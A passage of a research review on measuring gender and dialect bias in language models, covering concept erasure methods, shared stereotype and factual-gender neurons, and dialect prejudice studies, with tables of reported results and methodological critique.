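| Stereotype removed, factual gender spared | 0.184 | 3.780 | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| ELECTRA, unchanged | 0.367 | 1.360 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| Stereotype removed | 0.124 | 0.100 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
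| Stereotype removed, factual gender spared | 0.186 | 0.901 | 75.7% | 64.2% |
| BERT-large, unchanged | 0.099 | 1.363 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Stereotype removed | 0.033 | 0.061 | 77.0% | 72.4% |
| Stereotype removed, factual gender spared | 0.010 | 0.292 | 80.7% | 79.4% |

The filters changed the top layer of BERT-base and ELECTRA and the top four layers of BERT-large. In ELECTRA, the first filter reduced accuracy on women's pronouns to 28.0% and raised it on men's, so the model was apparently defaulting to "he". Sparing the factual dimensions fixed this and improved on the original model. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the stereotypes had been interfering with the correct answer.

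The separation was incomplete, however. In BERT-large, the second filter reduced the squared score by 90% for neutral nouns but also by 79% for gendered ones, so it removed much of the link between a noun like "queen" and "she" along with the stereotype. The test sentences were new, but they appear to use the same 104 nouns that Limisiewicz and Mareček divided among the probes' training, development and test sets, so results might be weaker on unseen nouns.

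The study did not test syntax directly. The closest measure is accuracy at predicting hidden words in ordinary English text, which fell from 51.6% to 48.9% in BERT-large with the second filter on four layers. In BERT-base it fell from 52.6% to 47.9% with one layer, and in ELECTRA from 49.9% to 43.4%. Losses of this size could include some grammatical information. Training a probe for grammatical role before and after filtering would test this, and removing an equal number of random dimensions would show how much damage to expect from removing any dimensions.

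Limisiewicz and Mareček found the stereotype dimensions in the vector of the masked pronoun, from which the model predicts "he" or "she". The vector of "nurse" itself may hold the stereotype in other dimensions, which would also make a bias study difficult.

### Protecting a second property

Later methods build the protection into the erasure. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) combined this protection with LEACE and changed the weights of Llama models instead of filtering their vectors. They proved that LEACE preserves the covariance between factual gender and the vectors under two conditions. The stereotype and factual gender must covary with the vectors in perpendicular subspaces, and the two must be independent given the vectors. They call the second condition strong and unlikely to hold.

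Their practical version therefore keeps a dimension only if its stereotype signal is small relative to its factual signal, and erases the rest. They learned the stereotype signal from 219 professions in sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", and the factual signal from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". They then used other professions to estimate how strongly stereotypical and factual gender each affected the model's choice between "he" and "she". The table gives the coefficient for stereotypes before the slash and the one for factual gender after it.

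| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.262 / 0.333 |
| LEACE without protection | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.084 / 0.157 |
| LEACE with protection | 0.128 / 0.187 | 0.119 / 0.206 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

Protection preserved some factual gender in all three models, but it also restored some of the stereotype. In Llama 3 8B, both coefficients rose by about 0.05. The covariances are consistent with this. In the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the protected version erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes and 54% to 69% of that with factual gender.

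Protection seems to matter more in translation. In an English-to-Czech translation model, erasure without protection widened the accuracy gap between male and female professions from 2.1 to 17.7 points. A setting that protected more dimensions resulted in a gap of 7.2 points.

Holstege and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, derive a projection that maps the directions that covary with an unwanted property to zero and leaves the directions that covary with a chosen task unchanged. Of all the projections that do both, theirs changes the vectors least.

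In the earlier example, with gender at (1, 0) and the syntactic shift at (0.6, 0.8), the only projection that meets both constraints turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.75x₂, x₂). It maps (1, 0) to zero and keeps (0.6, 0.8) exactly, so the 36% loss disappears. The projection amplifies noise more as the two directions get closer. If the syntactic shift were about (0.995, 0.1), the projection would turn (x₁, x₂) into (9.95x₂, x₂), which multiplies any noise in the second coordinate by ten. If the two directions were the same, no such projection would exist.

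Holstege and colleagues found that the method tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the task and the erased property were strongly correlated, both on the biographies and in detecting toxic text. In language models, it could change stereotypical bias while preserving factual gender.

A bias study could try to use this method the other way round, erasing grammatical role while preserving the covariance with the person's gender. With two groups, though, that covariance is proportional to the difference between their average vectors, so preserving it in the unbalanced "candidate" sample would keep the gap at 1.3, including the part due to grammatical role. As with LEACE, the researcher would first have to fit the projection on a sample with balanced roles.

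### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

The strongest evidence against a clean separation comes from Veloso and Schütze's *GKnow* (2026). They wrote prompts that call for a gendered answer, based either on a fact ("The sister is nice, isn't ...") or on a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't ..."), and studied how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B produce them.

They first looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between parts of a model that together account for a behavior. They compared each prompt with one whose subject had the opposite gender and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the model's answers. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

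The circuits for stereotypes and facts overlapped heavily, and in Llama they were largely interchangeable. The circuit for naming a person's gender from a stereotype fully recovered the model's performance when the clue was a pronoun instead. On average, circuits for naming a gender recovered more of the model's performance on tasks that also required naming a gender (77.2%) than on tasks that required a pronoun (72.9%).

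Next, they identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical answers and switched them off by setting them to zero or fixing them at their average value. These are the results for the top 50 neurons. Each probability is the expected answer's share among three options: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a third answer, such as "person" or "they".

| | Llama, unchanged | Llama, set to zero | Llama, set to average | OLMo, unchanged | OLMo, set to average |
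|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the stereotypical answer | 67.7% | 47.0% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 49.8% |
| Probability of the factually correct answer | 91.5% | 79.9% | 88.2% | 90.1% | 57.5% |
| Prompts where the stereotypical answer ranks first | 78.8% | 52.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Prompts where the factually correct answer ranks first | 100% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 73.1% |

On a test of stereotypes alone, every one of these changes would count as an improvement. In OLMo, however, the neurons mattered more for facts than for stereotypes. The probability of the factual answer fell by 32.5 points, compared with 13.9 for the stereotypical one. In Llama, the damage depended on the method, and fixing the neurons at their averages lowered the probability of the factual answer by only 3.3 points. Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect.

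Llama improved at most slightly on StereoSet, an established bias benchmark. With 50 neurons set to zero, the probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 65.3% to 62.6%, which was not a significant change in a sample of 104 sentences. Anyone who took this drop as successful debiasing would miss the loss of factual knowledge.

Veloso and Schütze also tried switching off only the neurons that contributed to stereotypical answers and not to factual ones. Zeroing the top 50 of these in Llama changed none of the model's preferred answers, and the probability of the stereotypical answer rose by 0.3 points. The neurons that matter for stereotypes apparently also matter for facts.

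### Shared neurons and separate directions

These results are a strong argument against removing bias by switching off neurons, but they don't show that stereotypes and factual gender share a direction. A linear method isn't limited to the fixed axes of individual neurons and can use any direction in the space, including one that combines thousands of neurons.

Suppose a stereotype shifts two neurons by (0.8, 0.6) and factual gender shifts them by (0.6, −0.8). Zeroing the first neuron removes only 64% of the stereotype's squared length, and it also removes 36% of factual gender's. Because the two shifts are perpendicular, projecting out (0.8, 0.6) removes the whole stereotype and leaves factual gender unchanged.

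The same objection applies to the overlap between circuits. A connection carries a vector with many dimensions, so two signals can pass through it along different directions. Some overlap is also inevitable because both kinds of prompt lead to the same answers. One neuron in OLMo's last layer lowers the probability of "she", "her" and "woman", and it contributes to pronoun predictions from names, from words like "sister" and from stereotypes. A neuron that close to the output may just help produce the word, regardless of why the model chose it.

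The method for finding the stereotype circuits could have added to the overlap. Veloso and Schütze made the contrasting prompt for a stereotypically female subject by replacing the subject with "male", a word with factual gender. The resulting circuit therefore includes whatever the model uses to process factual gender. Contrasting "nurse" with "mechanic" would isolate the stereotype better.

Still, the linear methods give little reason to expect that stereotypes can be cleanly separated from factual gender. Limisiewicz and Mareček weakened the factual gender of words like "queen" even when they tried to preserve it, and *Dual Debiasing* erased more than half of the covariance with factual gender in every layer it changed. Stereotypical and factual gender may partly lie on the same axis, with "nurse" a short way along it and "woman" much farther. Zhao and colleagues found two distinct components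 in ELMo, but ELMo is an older and much smaller model.

A researcher could use the prompts from *GKnow* to determine whether stereotypical and factual gender are linearly separable in Llama-3.1-8B, even though they share neurons. They could learn a stereotype direction from words such as "nurse" and "mechanic" and a factual direction from words such as "sister" and "brother", then measure the cosine between the two in each layer. Next, they could project out the stereotype direction and test the model on new words. If the model still answers the factual prompts correctly, the two kinds of gender are linearly separable. If both kinds of answer weaken together at every layer, erasing factual gender before measuring bias would also remove some of the bias. It would then be safer to compare occupations with one another, as with the midpoints of Spanish job titles, because this leaves the vectors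 unchanged.

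## When grammar and dialect carry the bias

Holding grammar constant, averaging it out or erasing it makes sense when grammar is a confounder, but is a mistake when stereotypes enter text partly through grammar. Two kinds of evidence suggest this happens. Writers put men and women into different grammatical roles, and language models produce different assessments of people depending on the grammar those people use, even when the text names no group.

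### Who does what in linguists' sentences

Linguists often invent sentences, such as "John ate the meal and Mary cleaned the dishes", to illustrate a point of grammar. *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences* (Kotek, Dockum and colleagues, 2021) covers all such sentences from three leading journals between 1997 and 2018. Student coders labeled the gender and role of each person mentioned. Men appeared 12,006 times and women 5,670 times, so women made up 32% of the total.

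Women were 30% of agents (people who do something), 35% of patients (people to whom something is done) and 43% of recipients. How often each group has a given role is more useful for a bias score. Men were subjects in 83% of cases (8,976 of 10,757) and women in 78% (3,769 of 4,814).

That gap of 5 points is much smaller than the 40 points in the "candidate" example. With the same 2-unit shift for objects, it would add only 0.1 to the bias score. But the gap depends on the topic. In sentences with romantic or sexual content, 76% of men and 59% of women were subjects, a 17-point gap that would add 0.34. In sentences about violence, the gap was under 3 points.

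Invented sentences are useful evidence because facts about the world hardly constrain them. An author who needs a sentence with a subject and an object can usually swap John and Mary without affecting the argument. The imbalance therefore probably reflects a habit of portraying men as the ones who act, which would make grammatical role a mediator. Kotek and colleagues summarize two earlier studies of syntax textbooks that also found men were more often subjects and agents. But such sentences are a tiny and unusual part of what language models learn from, and the gap in news or fiction could be quite different.

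Mentioning women more often doesn't necessarily close the gap. Women's share of the people in these sentences rose by about 5 points over the two decades, but the increase seems to have come from grammatical objects, while their share of subjects stayed about the same.

### Matched tweets in two dialects

A model can also stereotype people based on how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests this with African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. It adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

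Their main dataset had 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standardized American English (SAE). For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of 37 adjectives as the next word. The association of an adjective x with AAE is

q(x) = mean over pairs of log [p(x | AAE tweet) / p(x | SAE tweet)]

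The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt described a person as black instead, the top five were all favorable, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". A test that only names groups would therefore have missed the prejudice.

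Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to decide hypothetical trials in which the defendant's only statement was a tweet unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used SAE. For GPT-4 alone, the rates were 49.8% for AAE and 35.3% for SAE. In murder cases, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used AAE and 22.8% of those who used SAE.

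These are predictions, but they are closely related to embeddings. GPT-2 computes the probability of a next word x from h, the final contextualized embedding of the prompt's last word, and an output vector uₓ for each word in its vocabulary:

log p(x) = uₓ · h − log Z

Z is the same for every x and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hofmann and colleagues define stereotype strength as the average q of the adjectives that Americans associated with African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average q of the other adjectives. Z cancels in this subtraction, which leaves

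strength = (mean u of stereotypical adjectives − mean u of the others) · (mean h after AAE − mean h after SAE)

For GPT-2, stereotype strength is therefore a familiar kind of bias score. It measures how far a word like "be" moves along an axis of traits when the dialect of the quoted tweet changes.

### One grammatical feature at a time

The tweets in a pair can differ in more than grammar. In one pair, the translator replaced a reclaimed racial slur with "guy", a change that could by itself make a model less likely to predict "rude". Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested individual dialect features in short phrases, using GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

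| Feature | AAE phrase | SAE phrase | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be" for habits | she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| "finna" for the near future | she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| "been" without "has" | she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| No "is" or "are" | she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| "ain't" | she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
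| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
| "stay" for frequent habits | she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| No "-s" on the verb | she sing | she sings | 0.013 |
| Invented error, not in AAE | he am going | he is going | −0.005 |

All eight AAE features had a strength significantly above zero. "Be" had a strength of 0.111, which means that it makes a stereotypical adjective about 12% more likely relative to other adjectives. "Finna" is partly a difference in vocabulary and "-in" is partly a difference in spelling, but leaving out "is" changes only the grammar, and it still had about half the effect of "be". Longer sentences with at least three AAE features had a stronger effect than sentences with one (0.069 compared with 0.029).

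The invented error suggests that the models aren't simply penalizing bad grammar, though a single error is a narrow test. A broader test randomly altered about a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets. The strength of the effect was 0.048 for the altered tweets, compared with 0.097 for the real AAE tweets, even though the altered text was much harder for the models to predict. So up to half of the effect might come from a general reaction to nonstandard text. The true share is probably smaller, because random changes sometimes produce AAE features by accident, such as a missing "is".

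Other dialects had weaker effects than AAE. In translations of the same stories, the strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero.

### The dialect results in newer models

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the prejudice exists, but they disagree about its form. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on human preferences with three methods, and none changed its dialect associations much. Llama 3 originally associated both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with AAE, and neutral traits with SAE, a pattern that an average over all traits could hide.

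Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate two dialect versions of the same tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences mostly favored SAE but were often small to moderate, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69 for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination". When the models saw both versions side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. The models were rating the tweets' content, however, so a lower "articulation" rating is not quite a judgment that the author is stupid.

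Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, which they present as contradicting Hofmann's result. The two findings are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, not a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting Black people but not to respect a dialect.

AAE differs from SAE both in the race people associate with it and in its prestige. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on. They scored adjectives about tenants, neighbors and roommates after 260 sentences in each of the four varieties. All ten open-weight models associated AAE and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE. Nigerian Standard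 English scored better than SAE for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal.

Prestige therefore seems to matter in addition to race. The comparison is imperfect because Pidgin also differs more from standard English in its grammar, and because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

### Hedges, tag questions and sign-off names

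Differences between how women and men write are subtler than those between dialects. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether they affect the help people get from a model. Drawing on earlier research, they associated four features with women:

- hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think"
- tag questions, such as "isn't it?"
- collective reference, such as "we" and "our"
- expressive adjectives, such as "lovely"

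They associated men with direct statements, "I" and "my", and neutral adjectives. GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in both styles, and four models answered them.

Requests written in the style associated with women tended to get replies with shorter words and simpler sentences. GPT-4's emails were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 on a measure based on parts of speech. The abstract also describes the replies as shorter, but word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails. Politeness did not differ significantly.

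Mirroring the style of the request could explain the difference in formality between GPT-4's emails. The two kinds of request differed by about 15 points in formality and the emails by only 2.9, so the model would need to mirror only a fifth of the difference. Van Koevering and Field argue that the models are not just mirroring, because a request's formality explained less than 4% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails. But replies vary for many other reasons, which keeps that share low even if the model is mirroring.

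The rewriting is another problem. Human raters rated the women's style 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests. "Let's compose an email together" also invites a conversation, and in the published example the reply begins with "I'd be happy to help". If the measures included such openings, the reply would have scored as less formal even if the email itself was no different.

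In a second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each request. The name had no significant effect on any measure, while the effect of style remained. That effect is therefore less likely to come from the models inferring that the user is a woman. The study shows that a style has consequences, but not a social bias in the sense used here. Those consequences would still be unequal for women and men if women use that style more.

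The size of that inequality depends on how often people use these features. Hedges appeared in only 5.1% of full-sentence requests in the source data. If women made half of those requests and hedged twice as often as men, 6.8% of women's requests and 3.4% of men's would contain a hedge. Even if hedges alone caused the whole 2.9-point formality gap, women's emails would be only 0.1 points less formal on average (0.034 × 2.9).

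Linear probes on a small Llama 3.2 model identified the style with up to 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with up to 71.7%. Both probes were most accurate at layer 5, and the style probe worked about equally well with male and female names. Van Koevering and Field conclude that style and gender occupy largely perpendicular subspaces, although they write in their abstract that the two share the same representational space. Neither claim follows from the accuracies. Measuring the cosine between the two probes' directions would test them directly.

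The lower accuracy for names also doesn't show that the model encodes them weakly. The probes used the average vector of the whole request, to which a single name contributes little, while hedges and tag questions appear throughout. A probe on the name's own vector might be much more accurate.

### Should a bias score adjust for syntax?

In the "candidate" example, the bias score was 1.3 without adjusting for grammatical role and 0.5 with the adjustment. The best argument for the adjusted score is that a model with no stereotypes could still produce the other 0.8 if it represented grammatical objects differently from subjects and processed text in which women are more often grammatical objects. The unadjusted score therefore reflects the text as much as the model, and it changes when the researcher picks another corpus.

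The dialect study provides the best argument against adjusting for grammar. Its matched sentences have the same meaning, and in the single-feature tests often only the grammar differs. If a researcher projected the grammatical difference between AAE and SAE out of the vectors, stereotype strength would fall to about zero. The model would look unbiased, but it would still convict more speakers of AAE than of SAE when used without that correction.

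A stereotype can be in either factor of (p − q)(v · g), the formula for the shift due to grammar. For grammatical role, it may be in the difference in frequency, p − q, because people write about women and men differently. For dialect, it is also in the construction's own effect, v · g, because the model links a construction such as "she be drinking" to being lazy or ignorant. Balancing the sentences removes the difference in frequency but leaves this link in the model.

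Adjusting for grammatical role can also introduce an error. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are senior, and writers make every candidate the subject except junior women, whom they make objects. Every woman who is a subject is then senior, but only half of the men are. If seniority moves "candidate" 1 unit toward strength, women will look 0.5 units stronger than men among the subjects, even if the model ignores gender. Swapping the gender in the same sentence avoids this because everything else stays the same.

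Hofmann et al.'s results suggest that the adjusted number is not a safe lower bound. They ran each test on both matched and unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and the unrelated tweets also differ in topic.

| Decision | Matched tweets, AAE / SAE | Gap in points | Unrelated tweets, AAE / SAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 67.6% / 59.1% | 8.5 | 70.9% / 68.2% | 2.7 |
| Death sentence | 27.3% / 24.3% | 3.0 | 28.4% / 19.9% | 8.5 |
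| Low IQ | 65.2% / 60.5% | 4.7 | 70.7% / 59.9% | 10.8 |

Matching the texts for meaning made the gap smaller for death sentences and IQ but larger for convictions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend using both matched and unmatched texts. Matched tweets isolate the effect of the dialect itself, but because they remove differences in topic, they could understate the harm to people who write about different things as well as in a different dialect.

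The right choice depends on the research question:

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat women and men differently in the same construction? | The same sentence with the gender swapped |
| How differently does the model represent women and men overall? | Unadjusted sentences from the kind of text in question |
| Does the model judge people by their grammar? | Sentences with the same meaning and different grammar |
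| Do writers put women and men in different roles? | Counts of roles in the text, without embeddings |

A company that uses a model to screen job applications, for instance, could swap the names on them to check whether the model treats otherwise identical applications differently. But if the model penalizes AAE, Black applicants who use it could still get lower scores, and swapping names wouldn't reveal that penalty because it would be the same in both versions. The company would also have to rewrite applications in another dialect without changing their content, and compare scores across the applications it actually receives.
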